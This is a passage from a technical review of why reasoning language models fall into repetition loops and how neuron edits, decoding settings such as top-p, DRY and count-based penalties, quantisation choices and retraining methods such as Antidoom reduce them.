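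The team had chosen the neuron using those same 128 outputs. In 96 outputs from new prompts and random seeds, the edit reduced loops only from six to four, stopping five and causing three new ones. The number of outputs that ended on their own fell from 90 to 81.

| Model and edit | Loops in 128 outputs used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, 1 neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
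| E2B, 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B, 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B, 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The experts in the 26B model are groups of neurons that the model uses only for some tokens. The two-neuron edit to E2B worked better on new outputs than the one-neuron edit, but it made the model's lists less complete.

The team made five random edits of the same size and type in each model to check whether the choice of neurons mattered. The chosen edit to E4B beat all five with reasoning on and off, but the chosen edit to the 26B model did no better than the random ones. The rankings were also unstable. In E4B, the lists of the 100 highest-ranked neurons for different loops from the same prompt overlapped by only about 10% on average.

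Small edits can reduce some loops, but the results do not identify a general loop circuit. The edits were active from the first token, so they may have prevented loops from starting instead of helping the model leave them. Doan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about persistence because it changed the model only after repetition began.

Stopping exact repetition did not always let the model finish. The edited 26B and 31B models could still correct themselves endlessly when they could not recall a fact. Another edit to the 26B model, aimed at this self-correction, removed late verbatim loops but caused failures on prompts that had worked before. The team suggests that the parts of the model targeted by this edit may also support useful checking.

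### Why early intervention is cheaper

Each copy uses up tokens and, through self-reinforcement, makes the loop harder to leave. In the 10-token example, a loop at log-odds of 3 usually ends on its own within a few copies. Once the log-odds reach 9, a decoding rule would have to lower the score of every repeated token by 6 to restore the same chance of escape.

In Pipis and colleagues' test with the problem about numbers divisible by 22, QwQ-32B fixed the mistake in all 50 continuations from the small model's first contradiction, but made progress in only 34 of 50 from the later verbatim loop at the same temperature. The comparison is imperfect because the model needed a different step at each point, but it agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that teachers usually continue a loop that has already started.

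The best time to intervene is therefore while ideas are repeating but the wording still varies, or within the first few exact copies. Acting that early may interrupt useful rechecking. Duan and colleagues' early-warning method also flagged 24% to 34% of the outputs that never looped.

Where the model resumes matters as well as when. Raising the temperature leaves the repeated text in place, so it still influences every prediction. Deleting the copies removes their influence, because the model predicts only from the text that remains. But deleting back only to the first exact copy leaves the reworded repetition before it. Resuming from the last sentence that added something new avoids this, though a model that has not learned the next step may loop again from there.

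## Choosing the decoding settings

Decoding settings affect how long a model stays in a loop, though they cannot supply a step the model has not learned. Some common settings make it impossible for the model to leave the loop. Chen and Wang worked out when this happens by calculating the chance that a model already repeating itself will produce each further copy.

### How long a loop lasts

As long as a model stays in a verbatim loop, every next token is known in advance, so a program can calculate its probability under any decoding rule. For a loop of L tokens with probabilities q₁ to q_L, the probability of another full copy is again the product

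Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L.

The probability of at least m more copies is the product of Q over those m copies. If Q stays the same, this is Qᵐ, and the average number of further copies is

Q + Q² + Q³ + … = Q / (1 − Q).

Suppose a loop has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.999. Under pure sampling, which uses a temperature of 1 and discards no tokens, the probability Q of another full copy is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The loop then repeats 49.5 more times on average, which is about 1,000 tokens, and has a 37% chance of repeating at least 50 more times.

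With top-p at 0.95, the same loop never ends, because the loop's next token alone has a probability of at least 0.95. Top-p sampling therefore discards every alternative and rescales that token's probability to 1, so Q is also 1.

### When a loop is locked

A position in a loop is locked if the decoding rule leaves the loop's next token as the only choice. The condition depends on the rule:

- Greedy decoding locks a position if the loop's token is more probable than every other token.
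- Top-p, with p above 0.5, locks it if the loop's token has a probability of at least p.
- Min-p discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. It locks a position if the loop's token is the most probable and its strongest rival falls below that cutoff.

The table applies these conditions to four made-up cases. The probability not shown is spread over many weaker tokens.

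| Loop's token | Strongest rival | Greedy | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | Locked | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 0.88 | 0.01 | Locked | Open | Open | Locked | Locked |
| 0.92 | 0.05 | Locked | Locked | Open | Locked | Open |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |

A loop can still end if the model might choose a different token at even one position. If the model were certain to repeat 19 of the loop's 20 tokens but had a 0.5 probability of repeating the last, it would produce only one more copy on average.

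But repetition raises the probability of every token in a loop, so open positions tend to become locked. Chen and Wang took 150 repeated passages from each of their eleven models and checked whether every position was locked throughout the last ten repetitions. Depending on the model, this happened in 71% to 100% of the passages with top-p at 0.9, in 85% to 100% with min-p at 0.1, and in none with pure sampling.

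Unlocking a loop does not always end it within the token budget. If the model in the 20-token example ran at a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, which discards improbable tokens, and each position had one alternative token, the loop would repeat about 5,000 more times, or for 100,000 tokens. The tests showed a similar effect. At the recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6 and top-p, 59 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until the token limit. At the same temperature without truncation, the counts were 53 for Qwen3-4B and 40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

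### The order of temperature and truncation

Programs apply temperature and truncation in different orders. By default, Hugging Face's Transformers library applies temperature before top-p. llama.cpp, a program for running open models locally, applies top-p first. The table shows the effect in two made-up cases, each with two possible tokens and top-p at 0.9.

| Loop's token | Temperature | Temperature first | Top-p first |
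|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.7 | Rises to 0.92, then locks | Stays open, with a final probability of 0.92 |
| 0.92 | 1.5 | Falls to 0.84 and stays open | Locks before temperature applies |

When temperature is applied before top-p, lowering it makes locks more common, meaning that top-p more often removes every token except the one that continues the loop. At a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, a lock is certain once the model gives the loop's token a probability of 0.823, compared with 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the threshold is 0.854, compared with 0.95.

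When top-p is applied before temperature, temperature has no effect on locks. So a llama.cpp user who raises the temperature to free a locked model must also raise top-p or apply temperature first.

Top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, can also make locks more common if it runs before top-p. If the loop's token has a probability of 0.94 and the k tokens together have 0.98, rescaling raises that token's probability to 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, which is enough to lock the loop at a top-p of 0.95.

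### Penalties that stop growing

A repetition penalty lowers the raw scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Subtracting d from a token's raw score lowers its log-odds by d, provided that the other tokens keep their scores. With top-p, a position therefore stays locked as long as

log-odds of the loop's token − d ≥ log-odds of p.

In the 20-token example, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.91, and a top-p of 0.95 to 2.94. Any penalty up to the difference, 3.97, leaves the loop locked. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which locking begins. With top-p at 0.9, for example, a maximum penalty of 3 raises it from 0.9 to 0.9945. A penalty that keeps growing eventually unlocks the loop, provided that some probability remains on tokens that have not yet appeared and so carry no penalty.

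The common penalties grow in different ways:

- A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from every token that has already appeared.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier appearance. It keeps growing if the program counts over the whole text, but not if it counts only over a recent window, which is 64 tokens by default in llama.cpp.
- A multiplicative penalty divides positive raw scores by a fixed number and multiplies negative ones by it.
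- DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence copied from earlier text, and the penalty grows with the length of the match.
- The count term, which Chen and Wang propose, grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred.

The table applies these penalties to the 20-token loop, assuming that each token appears once per copy and that competing tokens have no penalty. For the multiplicative penalty, it also assumes a raw score of 20. The last column gives the share of test passages that stayed locked across the eleven models, with top-p at 0.9.

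| Penalty | Amount subtracted | Example at top-p 0.95 | Locked in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | 1.0 | Stays locked | 19% to 100% |
| Frequency, 0.5 over 64 tokens | At most 2.0 | Stays locked | 15% to 99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1 over 64 tokens | 1.8 | Stays locked | 7% to 99% |
| Frequency, 0.5 over the whole text | 0.5 more per copy | Opens after 8 copies | 0% |
| DRY, no formatting marks in the loop | 4.3 at a 5-token match, then more | Opens in the second copy | 0% to 2% |
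| Count term | At least 7.2 after 6 copies | Opens by then | 0% |

The low ends of the first three ranges come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, a presence penalty of 1.0 left at least 77% of the passages locked. The DRY results cover all the test passages, most of which were ordinary sentences.

### Why a multiplicative penalty is unpredictable

The multiplicative penalty depends on whether a raw score is positive or negative, but the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of the penalty. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) ran the same models with 5 added to every score and with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the greedy tokens were identical in the two runs. At a penalty of 1.3, 58% to 96% of them differed, partly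 because one early difference changes all the text that follows.

Real models also differ in where zero falls among their token scores. For tokens already in the text, the share of scores above zero ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so a penalty of 1.3 has different effects on different models.

The penalty is particularly harmful to structured output, because formats such as JSON must repeat the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. Suppose a closing bracket has a raw score of 20 and the runner-up has not appeared before. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the bracket's score to 15.4, so greedy decoding picks the runner-up even if the bracket was originally 100 times as probable. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the score to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks the runner-up only if the bracket was originally less than about six times as probable.

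Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON matching 200 real specifications. Without a repetition penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Applying the 1.3 penalty to only the last 64 tokens in llama.cpp gave a worse result, 12%, because those tokens contained much of the punctuation that JSON requires.

Even a repetition penalty of 1.1, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally, can hurt performance on other tasks. It cut the same model's success rate on a set of programming problems from 59% to 47%.

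Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw scores removes the dependence on the zero point. At 1.3, this change restored valid JSON to 97%. However, it suppresses less repetition at the same setting, and on four of seven models no setting up to 10 could match the original penalty at 1.15 or above.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY tries to leave ordinary reuse of words alone. If a token would continue a match of n tokens, and n is at least 2, the usual settings subtract

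0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻².

The penalty is 0.8 for a two-token match, 4.3 for five tokens and 23 for eight. To protect formatting, DRY doesn't extend a match across sequence breakers (by default newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks) and never penalises the breakers themselves.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often a new token continued a copied sequence of at least four tokens, which also counts harmless repetition. DRY lowered this rate from 12.4% to 6.5%. Disturbing the scores equally often without looking for matches had almost no effect, so the improvement came from targeting copied sequences. When people judged which output better avoided loops, they chose DRY's in 48% of cases and the unpenalised one in 7%, with the rest tied.

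The breakers also limit the penalty. If a loop has at most g tokens in a row without a breaker, a match can reach only g − 1 tokens, however many times the text repeats. The penalty then cannot exceed 0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³, and it is zero if g is 2 or less. Short lines, JSON records and quoted dialogue contain many breakers, so DRY can be weakest on the kinds of text that loop most.

To test this, Chen and Wang took 40 sentences per model and inserted a colon after every g tokens. They then checked the passages that top-p had locked.

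| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | 0% |

When the extra punctuation was semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY stopped the loop in every passage, so the blind spot comes from the breakers and not from the extra punctuation. The blind spot also appeared in ordinary generation, where across six models all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between breakers.

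Turning the breakers off removes these loops, but the share of valid JSON outputs fell from 31% to 18% for Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each share comes from only 45 outputs.

### Counting repeats instead

The count term looks back over the last 4,096 tokens for places where the same 24 tokens came just before. It counts how many of those places, c, continue with the same next token. From the second such case, it subtracts

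0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻².

The penalty is 0.8 when c is 2, 7.2 when c is 4 and 65 when c is 6. The largest penalty needed to unlock any position in the tests was 37.6. Breakers do not interrupt the count, so the penalty also works on short lines and records.

Chen and Wang tested the count term alone and together with DRY, and they call the combination DRY-C. They generated 1,800 structured outputs per setting from five models.

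| Setting | Outputs with a loop | Outputs that looped until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Some loops still appeared with DRY-C, but in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B they typically ended after five or six repetitions. Switching from DRY to DRY-C raised the share of outputs that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-identical lines, from 8.9% to 12.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.8% to 19.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some verbatim loops had apparently turned into looser ones, but the total share of repetitive outputs fell in both models.

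### What DRY costs

A good solution often repeats an expression exactly, and DRY penalises this repetition from the third token. The table shows the effect on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), requests to copy text exactly, and structured tasks with a single correct answer. The score for the structured tasks combines the share of required records that the model produced correctly with the share of its produced records that are correct.

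| Model and task | No penalty | DRY | DRY-C | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 79% | 18% | 11% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 75% | 11% | 6% | 39% |
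| Qwen3-4B, structured answers | 31.3% | 18.6% | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, structured answers | 31.5% | 24.8% | 22.9% | 26.8% |

DRY lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. In one case, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. On many of the other problems lost with DRY, the models ran out of tokens. When a structured task required the same long note in every record, both models inserted extra spaces into later copies, and none of their records matched.

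Weidmann and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy on Llama-3-70B, which scored about 92% on GSM8K with and without DRY. Their model was much larger, GSM8K is fairly easy, and they limited DRY to the last 1,024 tokens. With that limit, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points lower on MATH-500 than it did without DRY. A developer who uses DRY with a small reasoning model should therefore expect lower accuracy until tests show otherwise.

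The count term alone kept mathematics accuracy within one point of the unpenalised score, but it does less than DRY to encourage new items in a list. Four of the five models produced 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points fewer of the requested items with the count term than with DRY, though still more than without a penalty. The count term is also less widely available, because Chen and Wang implemented it as a modification to llama.cpp.

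It makes sense to add a penalty only after a test has found loops. On the structured tasks with correct answers, only one of the two models' 720 outputs without a penalty contained a loop, so DRY had almost no loops to prevent, and it lowered the scores.

### The LZ penalty for reasoning models

A frequency penalty applied over the whole text broke the loop in every locked passage in the tests, but it works badly in long reasoning. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that the penalty builds up on ordinary words and punctuation until the model can hardly use them. With a penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, QwQ-32B repeated one token until that token's penalty grew too large, then moved to another token and repeated that.

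Their alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from data compression. A compression program can replace a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, which takes fewer bits than storing new text. The penalty adjusts each token's raw score according to the number of bits needed to encode it, which puts tokens that continue a recent match at the greatest disadvantage. Only the last 512 tokens affect the penalty.

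Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 14B distilled Qwen model on AIME and GPQA problems, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The LZ penalty reduced loops to effectively zero, even under greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. The best multiplicative penalties left loop rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures. Computing the LZ penalty slowed generation by at most 0.55%.

These are strong results for reasoning, but they don't guarantee that the LZ penalty can end an established loop. At the recommended strength of 0.15, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the adjustment ranges from about −0.15 for a token that continues a long match to +2.55 for one absent from the window. The difference is therefore at most 2.7, less than the 3.97 needed to end the loop in the 20-token example. The penalty probably works by stopping repetition early, before the probabilities of the repeated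 tokens have risen.

The window also limits the penalty to fairly short cycles. The penalty would not detect a repeated 2,000-token argument, because the previous copy would lie outside the window. Developers who use other models, or whose models loop in long cycles, should test the penalty themselves before relying on it.

### Temperature as a trade-off

Raising the temperature makes it easier to leave a loop, but also makes the model more likely to choose a poor token, so a temperature that removes every loop can still give worse results. In the structured-output tests, pure sampling cut the number of outputs that looped until the limit from 59 to 24 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requested items produced rose from 34% to 40% for Qwen3-4B but fell from 66% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B.

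A higher temperature also does not correct learning errors, so the reasoning may still be longer than necessary. Once a model has been retrained to avoid loops, a low temperature may work better, as it did for Liquid AI's model.

Most developers of reasoning models advise against low temperatures. Google tells Gemini 3 users to leave the temperature at 1.0 because lowering it can cause loops, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026). The Qwen3.6 model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*, recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and no repetition penalty for general tasks in reasoning mode. Alibaba's Qwen team had recommended a temperature of 0.6 for the earlier Qwen3 models.

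Published advice can be inconsistent. PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two sets of values for reasoning tasks with the reasoning mode off. One set had a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and the other had a top-p of 1.0 and a top-k of 40.

Some providers no longer let users choose these settings on some models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k, and returns an error for presence and frequency penalties. Google also tells developers to remove the three sampling settings from requests to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the same three settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Developers using these models have to deal with loops in other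 ways, such as setting a token limit or running a program that detects repetition.

The recommended temperature does not prevent every loop. In the forum thread *Gemma4*, a user reported that a compressed 12B Gemma 4 model looped at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and that lowering the temperature to 0.85 did not help. A user in *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* described repeated reasoning and tool calls at the recommended settings. A temperature of 0.4 with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 seemed to work at first, but the repetition returned at around 30,000 tokens. Individual reports like these do not establish how common such failures are.

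### Compressed models

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits, to save memory and speed up generation. Too much compression can cause loops that temperature does not fix. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ, a quantisation method, to reduce two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per weight to 2. They counted a loop if a 20-token sequence appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. The table shows results on MATH-500 with a budget of 32,000 tokens.

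| Compressed model | Temperature | Accuracy | Loop rate | Reached the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

Raising the temperature clearly helped the compressed 32B model but hardly changed the compressed 8B model. Both remained far below their accuracy before compression, which was 93.0% for the 32B model and 92.4% for the 8B model.

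A short plan written by the uncompressed model raised the compressed 32B model's accuracy from 65.0% to 80.6%. This suggests that many of the compressed model's failures began because it could not find or keep to a line of reasoning, a problem that random sampling does little to correct. The same kind of plan raised the 8B model's accuracy only from 17.2% to 26.4%.

Loops can also cancel the speed gains from compression. On the benchmarks where 2-bit models became unstable but could still solve some problems, they generated each token faster than the uncompressed models but took more than four times as long overall. Tests with low output limits can hide this slowdown because they cut off the loops early.

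Compression to 4 bits was much safer. With the 4-bit format NVFP4, average accuracy across the benchmarks fell from 86.2% to 85.3% for the 32B model and from 84.8% to 80.9% for the 8B model, and almost every output finished its reasoning. If a heavily compressed model loops at its recommended temperature, the developer should try a version with more bits before adding penalties.

### Settings by task

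The settings below are starting points for models that let users control decoding. Developers should first measure the loop rate at the recommended temperature and top-p without a penalty, then check that any change reduces loops without lowering accuracy.

| Task | If loops are rare | If loops are common | Settings to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Recommended settings, no penalty | Count term alone, or the LZ penalty after testing | Greedy decoding unless tests support it, DRY on small models, frequency penalties over long text |
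| Structured output with many new items, such as lists and logs | Recommended settings, no penalty | DRY-C | Multiplicative penalties near 1.3, DRY without breakers |
| Structured output with exact values or repeated text | Recommended settings, no penalty | Count term alone, with a check of the values | DRY and DRY-C |
| Copying text a requested number of times | Recommended settings, no penalty | A token limit just above the expected length | DRY and DRY-C; the count term also causes many failures |

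## Retraining a model that already loops

Retraining changes the model's own probabilities, whereas a decoding penalty acts on every output and can damage text that needs to repeat. In July 2026, Liquid AI published a retraining method called Antidoom, which finds the token where each loop begins and trains the model to make other tokens more likely there.

### The Antidoom procedure

1. The developer runs the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops, and keeps the outputs that Liquid AI's four-repeat rule flags as loops.
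2. In each of these outputs, a program finds the first token of the first repeat, where the second copy begins. This is the rejected token.
3. The program lists the model's most probable alternatives at that point, filters out very short tokens and stray symbols, and keeps up to 20 as chosen tokens.
4. The developer balances the examples so that a few common tokens do not dominate them.
5. Training raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one, at that position only.
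6. Training stops once the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples.

Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me check the last sum again", checks the sum, and then starts the same sentence a second time. The second "Wait" is the rejected token, and the chosen tokens might include "The", "Now" and "Adding". The first check is only context, so training does not directly discourage it.

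The low temperature in the first step matters because a model that rarely loops provides few examples of loops to train on. *Athanor* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. An AI research agent trained a model on attempts sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which rarely looped, and after 25 steps the model's greedy outputs hit the token limit as often as before. The agent then generated a quarter of the attempts greedily so that more of them would loop and the reward could discourage it.

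Balancing matters because many of the rejected tokens are ordinary words, and suppressing them too strongly degrades reasoning. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Banning "Wait" would therefore probably remove few of the points where exact repetition begins.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, provide independent evidence that changing the start of a loop can be enough to prevent it. They took repetitive outputs from a Llama model, replaced the first two tokens of the repetition with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p at 0.9. Training can make this correction, but a program running during generation cannot, because it can detect the start of a loop only after more text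 has appeared.

Collecting 20,000 examples for the early LFM2.5-2.6B took about an hour on eight graphics processors, and training took another one to two hours on a single processor. Liquid AI trains a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights much smaller than the model, usually in one pass through the examples. It got the best results with fairly large adapters (ranks of 128 to 256) and learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

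### Training on one token instead of a whole answer

Ordinary preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), usually compares two whole answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. If the rejected answer has 3,000 tokens of sound reasoning before its loop, training also penalises that reasoning.

Antidoom uses final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed to stop models from overusing phrases and names, such as "Elara" in stories. Let Δ be a chosen token's raw score minus the rejected token's, and m the lead that training aims for. Each chosen token has the loss

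log(1 + e^(m − Δ)),

with a weight of (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. The preference loss is the weighted average over all the chosen tokens. The table uses the default m of 2.

| Chosen token's lead | Weight | Loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 2 or more | 0 | No effect |

Training therefore stops pushing a chosen token once its lead is large enough. Two more terms penalise changes from the original model's raw scores. One applies to the chosen and rejected tokens only after their scores have moved some distance, and the other applies to any change in the scores of all other tokens.

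Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B separately with FTPO and DPO on the same single-token examples, so the comparison isolates the training objective. The table shows results for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 unwanted phrases. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and another model graded the long stories.

| Training | Unwanted phrases removed | GSM8K | Long-story score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | 51.3 |
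| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 87.6% | 47.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 84.7% | 36.6 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 88.9% | 52.3 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 86.4% | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more phrases and did less harm, but it depends on its safeguards. When the team removed the cutoff at m, a separate writing-quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100. These tests covered overused phrases, so they support the training objective but don't show how well it removes loops.

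Preference training on whole answers can also reduce loops. To train *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, released in January 2026, Liquid AI generated five sampled answers and one greedy answer per prompt, and if any of the six looped, it used a looping answer as the rejected one. The loop rate fell from 14.98% to 4.32%, and reinforcement learning with an early repetition reward penalty then lowered it to 0.36%. The Antidoom tests used a different model and prompts, so it is unclear which method removes more loops.

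### Results for Antidoom

Antidoom training cut the early LFM2.5-2.6B's loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4%. Under greedy decoding, it also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's rate from 22.9% to 1% and raised that model's benchmark scores. Liquid AI measured these rates itself, on its own mix of reasoning-heavy prompts.

Lazaridis and colleagues confirmed that Antidoom removes verbatim loops from Qwen3.5-4B, but more than half of their retrained model's outputs still did not end on their own. A likely reason is that the chosen tokens come from the model's own predictions, so Antidoom can make the model choose another continuation but cannot supply a step the model never learned.

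Other models have had similar training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, from May 2026, describes an earlier preference stage of this kind, combined with a small reward term that discourages overuse of words such as "Wait". *Jais 3* applies the Antidoom recipe between imitation and reinforcement learning. All six models use the same objective and optimiser settings, but each trains on its own loops.

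### Lower temperatures after retraining

Like the early LFM2.5-2.6B, Qwen3.5-4B did best at low temperatures after retraining, and both models lost accuracy at a temperature near 1.0. Developers often recommend higher temperatures, saying that reasoning models need randomness to explore possible solutions. Liquid AI suggests that much of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures came from avoiding loops.

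This is a good explanation for these two models, but both are small, and it covers only the quality of individual answers. Sampling many answers and picking the best still requires the answers to differ, as does comparing several attempts in reinforcement learning. A model that still has learning errors may also need some randomness to leave a failed approach.

According to *LFM2.5-2.6B*, Liquid AI's August release post for the finished model, the company ran the model at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) on two agent benchmarks where it ran Qwen models at 0.6 to avoid loops. It still used 0.6 for its own model on most other benchmarks. After retraining, a developer should test several temperatures again instead of keeping the old recommendation.

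### Overtraining and further rounds

Liquid AI found that stopping training once the chosen token beat the rejected one in 35% of training examples typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. The 35% target is surprisingly low. Paech and colleagues used 85% in their main tests, but those tests were on overused phrases, so a developer should not copy that setting for loops.

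Once the first round has taught the model to avoid the tokens that started its original loops, it may reach new points where different tokens start a repetition. Liquid AI sometimes runs another round to target these new loops. The examples for that round should come from the retrained model, because the original model's outputs would not contain them.

A test on a much smaller model shows how stronger training can harm a model. In *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, the developer Quazim0t0 applied FTPO to a model with 86 million parameters and varied how strongly training held the model's scores to their original values. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, and a score for reusing relevant information from the context.

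| Hold on original scores | Loop rate | Change in perplexity | Reuse of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64% | – | 0.076 |
| Strong (3.0) | 52% | −0.1% | 0.075 |
| Medium (1.0) | 24% | +5.8% | 0.010 |
| Weak (0.4) | 10% | +15.4% | 0.000 |

The training that removed most of the loops also removed the measured reuse of context, which fits the evidence that loops and useful copying rely partly on the same attention heads. A decoding method that combined a repetition penalty with a search for better outputs eliminated the loops without any training. The test used only 90 outputs per setting, and larger reasoning models may have more capacity to separate copying from looping. Still, the loss of context reuse is a good reason to test copying after any repair.

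### Older training against repeated text

Developers had tried to train repetition out of models well before reasoning models. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a loss for each unwanted token c:

−log(1 − p(c)).

The loss grows as the model gives an unwanted token more probability. One version treats every earlier token in the text as unwanted unless it is the correct next token. The other has the model write its own continuation and penalises tokens in repeated sequences. Using both versions reduced repeated four-word sequences in greedy output from 44.2% to 5.8%. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7.

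Xu and colleagues found that unlikelihood training did not remove self-reinforcement. Their alternative, DITTO, trains the model on sentences copied many times. The target probability of each token is a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. With a fraction of 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training updates use ordinary text so that the model keeps its normal language skills.

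After this training, the probability of another copy fell with each repetition instead of rising. Under greedy decoding, DITTO reduced repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9% and improved perplexity from 25.7 to 24.3. Unlikelihood training removed more repetition, but human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. DITTO acts mainly on what keeps a loop going, whereas Antidoom acts on the token that starts the exact repetition. The experiments used a small model and short passages, so they do not show how well DITTO would work on long chains of thought.

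### Repairing pruned models

Pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes less computing power to run, can increase repetition even when standard test scores hardly change. In tests by Lee and colleagues, pruning a Llama model and then retraining it on ordinary instructions raised its repetition rate under greedy decoding from 26.6% to about 63%.

The team describes the risk of a repetitive output with the bound

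P(repetitive output) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ,

where R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for another token, and ℓ is the number of further tokens needed for the output to count as repetitive. Suppose R is 0.10, ρ is 0.99 and ℓ is 100. The bound is 3.7%. Halving R lowers it to 1.8%, while reducing ρ to 0.97 lowers it to 0.5%. Making loops easier to leave can therefore help more than making them rarer. But if the decoding rule locks even one position, ρ is 1, and the bound falls only if the model enters fewer loops.

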